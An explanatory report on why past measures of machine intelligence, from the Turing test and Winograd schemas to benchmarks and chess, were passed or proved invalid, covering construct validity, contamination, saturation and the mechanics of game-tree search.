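# Abandoned yardsticks of machine intelligence and why each one failed

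## What a measure of machine intelligence must do, and how it can fail

Since 1950, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used indirect measures to judge how close machines are to human intelligence, such as whether a machine can hold a conversation or win at chess, how many operations it performs each second, and how many exam questions it gets right. This report calls any such test or number a yardstick. Most of the yardsticks that people once trusted have dropped out of use. Machines passed some of them, and others never measured what their users hoped.

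Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so researchers have to build a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. It gives intelligence as its example of a debated concept that has to be measured by proxy.

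Today the usual proxy is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems. Bean and colleagues divide a benchmark into the phenomenon of interest, the task and the metric. In GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the key. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers say it measures. A good score is evidence of that ability when construct validity is high, but may be irrelevant or misleading when it is low. Since nobody can try a system on every possible input, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds the practical requirement that success on the benchmark's sample of tasks go along with success outside it.

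### Why one score predicts many skills in people

A person's score on one mental test is good evidence of how well they would do on others. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. *High-performing teams* gives the example of a pupil with high marks in botany, who would probably also have high marks in mathematics, music and languages. Scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively with one another, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. They summarise it in a single statistical factor, *g*, or general intelligence, which typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in intelligence tests, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*.

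The factor is also among the best predictors of performance at school and at work, according to *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*. The choice of tests doesn't matter much. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that if a large group of people take two quite different sets of mental tests, the two *g* factors correlate highly. We can therefore learn a good deal from an hour-long written test about what a person could do on tasks that weren't on it.

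The same article concedes that what causes the skills to go together is still a mystery. If psychologists knew the cause, engineers could look for it in a given machine. Without that knowledge, the link is established only for the population in which psychologists observed it, and researchers have to test whether it holds for anything else.

AI models' success at olympiad mathematics did not carry over to telling the time. A person who can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, can almost certainly read a clock with hands. In 2025 Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points on the olympiad problems, enough for gold. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field from Stanford University, records that result and also reports that the best model on ClockBench, a benchmark of analogue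 clock faces, read them correctly 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. Models have improved since. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) puts the best at 66.7% in September 2026, up from 13.3% a year earlier. The gap may well close, but the olympiad result will still have been poor evidence of whether models could read clocks, which had to be tested directly.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, put the general point by way of a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the arm has no pulse, and nobody who saw a zero would conclude that the robot had died. Psychologists choose and calibrate the questions of a test on a defined population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and the meaning of a score depends on that calibration. Sühr and colleagues write the answer to question *i* as

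X_i = α_i + λ_i·ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the test-taker's true level of the trait, λ_i is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, α_i is a constant for that question and ε_i is noise. A fair comparison between two groups requires what statisticians call measurement invariance: test-takers with the same ξ must have the same spread of answers, whichever group they belong to. Researchers can check this by giving the questions to a sample of people and a sample of machines and comparing the values of α and λ that fit each. If those values differ, a person and a machine with equal scores need not have equal amounts of the trait, and the trait may not exist in the machine at all.

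This argument is about what a score means, and it leaves the score with some value. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing people and machines on human tests can give valuable insight into what the machines can do. A system that answers the questions on a law exam has shown that it can do that much, but we need separate evidence that it can do the rest of a lawyer's work.

### Ways of failing

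Benchmark designers often do not supply that evidence. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles they reviewed offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They drew their sample from leading academic conferences and left out tests that companies publish on their own, so practice across the whole field could be better or worse.

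The failure nearest to the clock example is that a machine does the task without the ability that people need for it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks calls the resulting error mistaking performance for competence. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, took the case of a program that correctly labelled a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy. A person who can do that can also point to the baby, and would see at once that a collage of baby parts is no baby. The image systems of 2015 could do neither reliably. (Systems have changed a great deal since, but the error in reasoning is the same whenever someone makes it.)

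A machine sometimes succeeds by a shortcut, a regularity in the test that yields right answers without the ability being tested. Something similar can happen with personality questionnaires, although they have no right answers. Agreeing with some statements raises the score for a trait and agreeing with others lowers it, so a system that gives the same reply to every statement scores near the middle of the scale. Human averages are also near the middle, between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale of 1 to 5 in one sample that Sühr and colleagues cite. A model that ignores the content of the statements can therefore score like an average person, and Sühr and colleagues report that some language models do answer this way.

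Other yardsticks measure an input rather than an ability. Operations per second, for example, measure the speed of the hardware available to a program, and a computer can run a useless program as fast as a useful one.

A human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks, sets the level that machines are supposed to reach. Only 32.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed compared their results with one. A baseline can also rest on too few people. ClockBench has 720 questions about 180 clocks, but the human score in its first study, 89.1%, came from five people, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Five people may be enough to show that clocks are easy for humans, but they are too few to settle whether a machine that scores 88% is below human level. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems in chemistry and biology,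 asks developers to state how they recruited participants, how many took part, what qualifications they had and what conditions they worked under. Even with these details, "human level" can mean the level of the average adult, a trained professional or the best person alive, and these can be far apart.

Contamination and errors in the answer key can both make a test's scores misleading. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, and Bean and colleagues consider it likely even when developers act in good faith. When researchers wrote new questions similar to those in GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, which points to contamination in the original results. If the key to a 100-question test has five mistakes, a system that answers everything correctly will score 95. This is the noise ceiling, the highest score a correct system can expect when some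 of the items are faulty. A score of 99 on such a test should worry people more than a 95, since a system could hardly reproduce the key's mistakes without having seen the key.

As scores rise, the best systems bunch together. A benchmark is saturated when they score so close to its ceiling that nobody can tell them apart. Small gaps mean little even when scores are further from the ceiling. If two equally good systems each answer 90% of questions correctly on average and their errors are independent, their scores on a 500-question test will differ by three points or more about one time in eight by chance. Stanford HAI reports that on benchmarks of professional work such as tax and corporate finance, where scores run from 60% to 90%, as little as three points separates the top 15 models.

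Saturation also depends on the scoring rule. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 simple prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. On single tries, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time, so the benchmark looked saturated. When models had to be right every time across repeated tries and closely related versions of a prompt, the same five averaged 85.8% and ranged more widely, from 80.5% to 92.4%.

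Goodhart's law says that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. Benchmarks are inherently vulnerable to this because they make performance an explicit target for optimisation, which *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* counts among their merits. Developers do aim at that target, and this can distort the results even if no questions leak. Bean and colleagues describe how, over years of work on a popular benchmark, the techniques that survive are those that suit its particular tasks, so scores improve more than the wider ability does. Financial and legal incentives add to the pressure. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) considers companies that use benchmark scores to show that they comply with regulations, and proposes that they disclose how hard the questions are, whether anyone has checked for contamination and when the benchmark was last substantively updated. It calls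 transparency "a weak governance instrument", but a precondition for stronger ones.

### Passed, or never valid

People have stopped using some yardsticks that machines passed and others that were never valid. When machines pass a valid yardstick, its earlier results remain correct. GSM8K is close to this case. Bean and colleagues judge it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics despite contamination, so the high scores of recent models do show, roughly, that machines can do grade-school mathematics. Scores on a yardstick that was never valid gave no information about the ability in question, even when they were low.

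Many cases are mixed because a test's validity depends on the claim it is used to support. Bean and colleagues are less comfortable with GSM8K when people use its results on mathematics problems to make claims about logical reasoning in general. Similarly, chess was always a sound test of skill at chess. To find out whether a yardstick ever supported the broader claim, one would check whether, before machines mastered it, the systems that scored higher were also better at other things.

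### The AI effect and the moving goalposts

Once machines can do a task, people tend to stop saying it requires intelligence. This is called the "AI effect". Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described it in *Machines Who Think* (2004) as an "odd paradox" in which other disciplines absorb AI's successes and AI researchers are left with only the unsolved problems. A popular version, known as Tesler's theorem, is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet".

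Some people think that sceptics do this unfairly, and accuse them of moving the goalposts. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard recounts a friend's view that most people in 1995 would have called the intelligence of today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. Béchard also reports the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's suggestion that people demote each newly mechanised skill to preserve humanity's distinction. The accusation has some basis. *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* asserts that language models do not reason "by any reasonable definition of reason". Yet Kelly and colleagues, writing in November 2026, list formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, among the things that such models have helped to achieve, and a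 definition of reasoning that excludes this work needs some defence.

Sceptics accused of moving the goalposts reply that people valued chess and exam questions only because, in humans, skill at them comes with many other skills. When a machine has the one skill without the others, they argue, it is sensible to think less of the test. The essay *Summits and Goalposts* uses the term "false summits" for achievements that looked sufficient for intelligence or understanding until a machine reached them, and calls the accusation of moving goalposts "too quick". Some tests were also broad from the start. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recalls that in 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines able to joke, fight, take part in office politics, read Shakespeare and grease a car. Anyone who still holds machines to that standard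 has not moved the goalposts. Béchard grants his friend most of the argument but still feels that something is missing.

Each side's argument has a weakness. The charge of bias addresses critics' motives, but biased critics may still be right about the test. Sceptics can call any success a false summit, however large it is, and if they don't say what would count as the true summit, no result can prove them wrong. Knowing when an objection was first made helps a little in particular disputes. An objection recorded while machines were still failing a test cannot be a reaction to their passing it, but one that appears only afterwards has to be judged on its argument alone.

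## The Turing test and the Winograd schemas proposed to replace it

Conversation is the oldest yardstick of machine intelligence. Philosophers and AI researchers published the best-known objections to it between 1980 and 1995, when machines were still failing the test badly. Language models have since begun to pass, and the trials have produced enough data to check some of the critics' claims.

### The imitation game

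The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950). He began with the question "Can machines think?", which would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions had to follow ordinary usage, an opinion poll would settle the question. He thought this absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

In the game, an interrogator sits in a separate room and exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, known to the interrogator only as X and Y. The man tries to pass for the woman, the woman tries to help the interrogator, and at the end the interrogator says which is which. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Typing hides voices and faces but leaves almost any subject open, from chess to poetry.

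Turing also made a forecast, which people have often confused with the rules. He wrote that in about fifty years, computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He was close about the hardware, since a home computer in 2000 had roughly that much working memory. *Who are you?* (2026), a paper on machines that imitate particular people, points out that the five minutes and the 70% belong to this forecast. The criterion for passing was the comparison with the man. Turing seems to have distinguished the two, since he said in a 1952 BBC broadcast that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025).

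### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT described ELIZA, the first famous conversation program, in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords and applied a stored rule to them, so someone who typed that she was unhappy might get back a question about being unhappy. Users still credited the program with understanding, a tendency now called the ELIZA effect.

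The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, made the game a public event. Each year's best program won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. Temtsin and colleagues report that the organisers also offered $25,000 and a silver medal for fooling half the judges in the three-player game, and $100,000 and a gold medal for passing a version that required a robot body. The organisers tried conversations of 5 to 25 minutes, but nobody won silver or gold.

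The computer scientist Stuart Shieber criticised the first contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Each contestant, human or machine, talked about a single topic. The winning program's topic was whimsical conversation, in which an irrelevant reply can pass for wit. Three judges mistook a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer, one of them because no human, the judge thought, would know so much. Shieber thought the prize was premature. He argued that a prize for flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day would have led contestants to work on better springs for jumping, which would have taught nobody about aerodynamics.

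In 2014 the organisers of an event marking the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. It had fooled about a third of the judges in five-minute conversations, and the organisers mistook Turing's forecast for a pass mark. The developers had presented the program as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its ignorance and its poor English.

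### Language models and the persona prompt

In the online game "Human or Not?", more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall but in only 60% of games against a machine, according to *Who are you?*. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) gave participants five minutes with one partner. Participants judged OpenAI's GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and ELIZA 22% of the time. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, since participants judged real people to be human more often than they did GPT-4. Another weakness of two-party games is that an interrogator inclined to call everyone human raises the machine's score.

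Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, returned to the three-player format. Interrogators chatted with another participant and a machine on a split screen, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid online studies. They played 1,023 games. Because interrogators had to choose between the two, a machine they couldn't tell from a person should win about half its games.

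Two of the models, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1, each played with two prompts. The short prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave background such as recent news. The longer prompt also gave it the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. The study included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. A further study, with 205 Prolific participants, ran 396 games of 15 minutes each. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

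| Machine | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |

With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its five-minute games. Without the persona, they chose it in 36%. The longer games partly answered the complaint that five minutes is too short. Players exchanged nearly three times as many messages, and both Llama and GPT-5 still passed (OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then).

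ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, won 27% of its five-minute games with Prolific participants, three points short of the 30% that Goostman's organisers accepted as a pass in 2014.

In New Zealand, Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result. They used Turing's own scoring, kept the players in supervised rooms and set no time limit. In 37 games GPT-4-Turbo imitated a human, and in another 37 a man imitated a woman. Interrogators correctly identified the computer 36 times but the man only 16 times. Temtsin's team suspects that machines passed in other studies because the time limits were short.

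That explanation doesn't fit very well. The New Zealand games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, about as long as Jones and Bergen's longer ones, and a game's length did not predict whether the interrogator was right. The model and its instructions seem more likely causes. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and the researchers told it to write formally, use at most two sentences, and make frequent grammatical errors, an odd combination for a student chatting. In Jones and Bergen's study, changing the prompt alone was enough to double a model's score.

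A Finnish trial in May 2026 also counts against the time-limit explanation. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, set no time limit, and their 36 games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because developers have much less Finnish text than English to train on. At the end of the games, judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The sample is small enough that the 95% confidence interval still includes judges who are right about twice as often as they are wrong.

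The Finnish model also wrote its own role prompt, using the same description of the game that the human players read. Needing a researcher's prompt had looked like a limitation of the models. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen suggested that they can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. ChatGPT 5.2 apparently could work it out, with some help from a rule that matched the length of its answers to the human's. Judges who relied on language did especially badly. They took slang and missing commas as signs of a person and were wrong more often than right.

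In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) extended the Turing test beyond chat to tasks such as word association and image captioning. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and found the gap narrowing. Jones and Bergen leave trials with expert interrogators to future work, but in their sample, people who said they knew more about language models were no better at spotting them.

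### What a pass is evidence of

If a test measures intelligence, more capable systems should score higher on it. But in Jones and Bergen's results, GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, even though GPT-4o can write programs and answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, while ELIZA can only rearrange sentences. Telling GPT-4.5 to be shy and use slang doubled its score without making it more capable.

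The interrogators' methods help explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of the most accurate verdicts came from interrogators who judged a player to be human because the player didn't know something. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a human.

Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford had warned of something like this in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995). They argued that a machine has to hide whatever it does better than people in order to pass, so researchers who adopt the test as their goal will spend effort on imitating human failings. Hayes and Ford wanted machines that extend human abilities instead. They were right that imitating human failings helps a machine pass. One of the prompts for GPT-4 in the earlier two-party study included the line "You're pretty bad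 at math". Their warning about the direction of research has held up less well. Developers mostly trained language models to be useful, and the ability to pass was a by-product that a page of instructions could bring out.

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that the Turing test was too hard for anything that hadn't lived as a human. An interrogator could ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal. People's answers to such questions depend on a lifetime of associations that they are barely aware of, which French called subcognitive. He thought no machine could reproduce the pattern of human answers without similar experience, so the test would detect only human intelligence.

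Language models make French's first claim doubtful. They have never fallen in love or felt the wind, but questions about human experiences were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's games, perhaps because people have written so much about those experiences. Few interrogators ask questions like French's, so a well-prepared one might still win. Segersven and Henttonen mention a trial among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. French's other claim, that the test is about being human rather than being intelligent, is close to what Jones and Bergen concluded 36 years later.

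The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 that a machine could pass the Turing test without any intelligence. In his example, programmers write down every sensible conversation of a given length, and the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the next line. Block compared its intelligence to a toaster's. If such a machine is possible even in principle, intelligence can't consist only in passing the test, because it also depends on how the machine produces its answers.

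Block's example would need too large a table to describe any real machine. If an interrogator can choose among a million sensible messages at each turn, a typical five-minute conversation in Jones and Bergen's study, with about four messages from the interrogator, would require (10⁶)⁴ = 10²⁴ entries. A 15-minute conversation, with about eleven, would require 10⁶⁶, far more than the Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. A machine that passes must therefore use a more compact method than looking up whole conversations. It could still rely on a small set of tricks for the things interrogators usually say, and longer questioning is a reasonable defence against that. ELIZA's score among Prolific participants was 27% in the short games and 17% in the long ones.

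John Searle argued in 1980 that following rules for handling symbols is not enough for understanding. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass back answers that a native speaker would accept. Searle argued that the man understands no Chinese, and that a computer running a program is in the same position. Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system may understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, and so become the whole system, but still not know what a word meant.

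Searle's argument applies to any test of behaviour. If he is right, passing an exam or repairing software can't show that a machine understands, either. But the room can still do everything a Chinese-speaking adviser could do by letter, which may be all that matters to someone who wants to know what work machines will take over. Turing had already answered doubts about inner life by arguing that we can't look inside other people either, and that we assume they think by polite convention.

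In a *Nature* comment from February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) also appeal to behaviour, answering yes on the evidence of what language models do. Johnson, writing for their university, connects the argument with Turing's game and says of the machine that can pass as human, "that future is here". (Leon Bergen, one of the comment's four authors, is not the Bergen of the three-party study.) The opposing view is that we should be more careful about what behaviour implies in language models than in people, because we took the concept of intelligence from the human case and know that engineers built the models to predict text.

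Behaviour is evidence of intelligence, but a pass is strong evidence only if systems without intelligence rarely do as well. ELIZA won about a fifth of its games, so passing after a few minutes of small talk is weak evidence. The many other things that models can now do make a stronger case for human-level ability. Jones and Bergen point out that the test does have one advantage over a fixed set of questions. Interrogators can ask whatever they like and press on a weak answer, so a machine can't pass by memorising the answers.

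### A test of common sense

Hector Levesque, a Canadian computer scientist, wanted a test that could be graded automatically and that no program could pass by bluffing. He proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 and published it in 2011. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, and three of them took part in that history. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern helped Levesque create the challenge, and Vid Kocijan, as a graduate student, built one of the systems that defeated it.

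A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words, which change what a pronoun refers to. Levesque's standard example goes like this:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. A rule of thumb, such as always choosing the noun nearest the pronoun, would give the same answer both times and be wrong once, because the sentences differ only in their last word. The organisers planned to use one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so such a rule would score 50% on average. To do better, it seemed, a program would have to know that an object fits only into a larger container. People use this knowledge so easily that they hardly notice the pronoun is ambiguous.

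The last word can itself give away the answer, so Levesque ruled out pairs that word associations would solve. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" doesn't qualify, because "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Winograd schemas are named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis had a pair of sentences in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" either feared or advocated violence.

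Good schemas were hard to write. Davis managed about three an hour, and the standard collection has fewer than 300 sentences. Several colleagues had doubts from the start. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that clever engineers would find brute-force ways to handle this one kind of sentence without getting any closer to understanding language.

For some years the schemas seemed too hard for machines. The only contest took place in 2016 at a major AI conference. Six systems began with a qualifying round of 60 pronoun problems, mostly from published books and articles, and none did well enough to go on to the schemas. The best got 58% right. Most of the others contained only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and did no better than chance on new problems.

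Language models then overtook the challenge in about two years. A language model estimates how probable a piece of text is, so one simple method is to replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and choose the more probable sentence. Researchers also got better results with fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular kind of problem. These are some of the scores that Kocijan and colleagues collected for a standard set of 273 sentences:

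| Year | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rule-based system with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Purpose-built language model | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, without fine-tuning | 88.3% |

In one study, people scored 92.1% on 143 of the schemas, and by the end of 2019 the best machine did about as well.

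### Shortcuts, and the attempt to repair the test

Some sentences broke Levesque's rule against associations. In one, a tree crashes through a roof in a storm and the narrator has to get "it" repaired. A program can work out that "it" is the roof without understanding what happened, because "repaired" is associated with roofs and not with trees. Adam Trichelair and colleagues counted 37 such sentences among the 273, or 13.6%. These can't be the main explanation for the high scores, because a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score about 57%.

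Yanai Elazar and colleagues offered a fuller explanation in 2021. They blamed lax scoring, such as giving credit for one sentence when a system gets its twin wrong, as well as clues left in the sentences and knowledge that leaked in from the large training sets. When they corrected for these, scores dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues largely accept this explanation, but note that the analysis covered systems trained on labelled examples, so it doesn't account for a model like GPT-3, which got 88.3% without any fine-tuning.

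Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues released WinoGrande in 2019 to make the test hard again. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences, then used a program to filter out the easy ones. They reasoned that if a simple classifier could answer a sentence, it probably contained a giveaway. The program trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using a language model's numerical representation of each sentence, and removed the sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers got right. It repeated this until 12,282 sentences were left.

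The filter also weakened the test by often removing one sentence of a pair and keeping the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining sentences had no twin, and in the original design the twin had made rules of thumb useless. The quality of the questions suffered too. One question is about a waiter who couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the tables, or the tablecloths, "were square", so the sentence contains its own answer. WinoGrande was harder at first. The best system in its original paper scored 79.1%, against 94% for people, but by 2021 another had reached 91.3%.

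Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the challenge was easy for people and easy to grade, as intended, but had failed as a test of commonsense reasoning. Their main evidence was that systems that solved schemas still couldn't use the same knowledge elsewhere. Models that picked the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation for their choice. Translation programs often made similar mistakes. In German, a shovel is feminine and a rake is masculine, so a program has to work out which one was poorly made before it can translate "it" correctly.

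Those failures were specific to the systems of that period, and the paper shouldn't be read as a judgment of today's models, which are much better at everyday questions. Even then, the scores had some value, because they rose with general ability from GPT-2 to GPT-3, as a valid test's scores should. Fine-tuning disrupted this relationship. After fine-tuning on this one kind of problem, RoBERTa scored slightly higher than GPT-3, though GPT-3 could do a far wider range of things.

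Because people use common sense to resolve these pronouns, the designers assumed that machines would have to as well. They also considered asking systems to explain their answers, which might have exposed the gap earlier, but left this out because nobody had a clear way to grade an explanation. Kocijan and colleagues write that if the test had included explanations, their paper would probably have been about how hard the results were to evaluate.

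## Chess and Go

Sixty years before the Winograd schemas, researchers had similarly assumed that a machine would have to think to play chess well, because people do. From the 1950s to 1997, chess was probably the best-known test of progress in AI.

### Why chess seemed to require thought

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, made the case for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) because its rules and goal are exact and the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. He predicted that if a machine played well, people would have to either accept that thinking could be mechanised or narrow their idea of what thinking is. He doubted that chess had much practical importance, but he hoped the methods would carry over to problems such as translation and circuit design.

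Claude Shannon's arithmetic seemed to rule out winning by calculation alone. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so a move and a reply can be played in about 10³ ways, and a game of 40 moves by each side in about 10¹²⁰ ways. A machine that checked a million of these games every second would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ years to choose its first move. Since no machine could check them all, a good one would apparently have to select the moves worth examining, as a strong human player does.

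Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who created some of the first AI programs, wrote in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958) that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Simon had predicted in a 1957 talk, which he and Newell published the next year, that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

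Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, suggests that part of the field's early optimism may have come from the belief that solving chess was roughly equivalent to solving AI as a whole. He quotes a 1983 account by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recalled that the first researchers were convinced that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour and that chess was as good a place as any to find them. In hindsight, Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought the existence of many superb chess players with no other unusual gifts should have been a warning.

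*The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of about 0.24 between people's chess skill and their fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Variation in one therefore accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other.

In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Geneticists work with *Drosophila*, the fruit fly, because it is cheap to keep and breeds quickly, and much of what they learn from it also holds for other species. Chess was similarly convenient. Cohn points out in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* that programmers can easily write down a game's rules and let a machine practise in simulation, and that games require skills that are useful elsewhere, such as planning a sequence of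 actions. But nobody yet knew whether findings about chess would also hold for other kinds of thinking.

### How a program chooses a move

A chess program starts from the current position and lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on. These possibilities form a game tree, which is far too big to search in full. The program therefore stops after a certain number of plies (a ply is one move by one side) and scores each position it has reached with a formula called the evaluation function. In Shannon's example, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for factors such as weak pawns and freedom of movement. A score of +3 means that White is ahead by the value of three pawns.

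The program then works backwards from the scores, using a rule called minimax. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each of White's moves is worth only the lowest score below it. White chooses the move for which that value is highest. Here is a small tree, two plies deep:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value to White |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +5, +4 | +3 |
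| B | +2, +8, +1 | +1 |
| C | +6, +4, +5 | +4 |

White should play C. Move B could lead to +8, but only if Black blundered.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move while examining fewer positions. The replies to A show that White can get at least +3. The first reply to B scores +2, so B can't be worth more than +2, and the program skips B's other two replies. It has to examine all three replies to C, for a total of seven positions instead of nine. If it had started with C, it could have rejected A and B after one reply each and examined only five.

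Alpha-beta pruning saves more work the deeper a program searches. With 30 moves in every position, a tree eight plies deep ends in about 656 billion positions. If the program always looks at the best move first, pruning cuts that to about 1.6 million. Real programs can't order moves perfectly, because they would have to know the best move before searching, but they can get close enough to look much further ahead than they could without pruning.

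Shannon expected a program that searched every line to a fixed depth to be slow and weak, and he preferred one that followed only the promising lines. Such selective programs proved hard to write because they could wrongly discard the move that mattered. In a match in 1966 and 1967, a program that searched every line, from Kronrod's institute in Moscow, beat a selective program from Stanford 3–1.

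Joe Condon and Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured what depth was worth in the early 1980s, when they had copies of their program Belle play one another with different search depths. Chess players use the Elo rating system, in which a player rated *R* can expect to score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R′ − R)/400))

per game against an opponent rated R′, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%. Belle's rating rose from about 1,235 at four plies to about 2,330 at nine, or roughly 220 points per ply, although later plies added less than earlier ones. The deepest-searching copy played like a master and the shallowest like a weak club player, yet both had the same knowledge of chess.

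### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue took this approach much further. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002), written by the machine's builders, describes a 30-node parallel computer with 480 custom chess chips, each of which could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. During the 1997 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, the whole system averaged about 126 million positions a second, or about 23 billion in three minutes, a typical time for one move. Calling this brute force is a little unfair, because the evaluation function recognised some 8,000 board patterns and grandmasters had helped to tune it.

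Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. In the May 1997 rematch, he won the first game and lost the second. The next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth to take the match 3½–2½. This was forty years after Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

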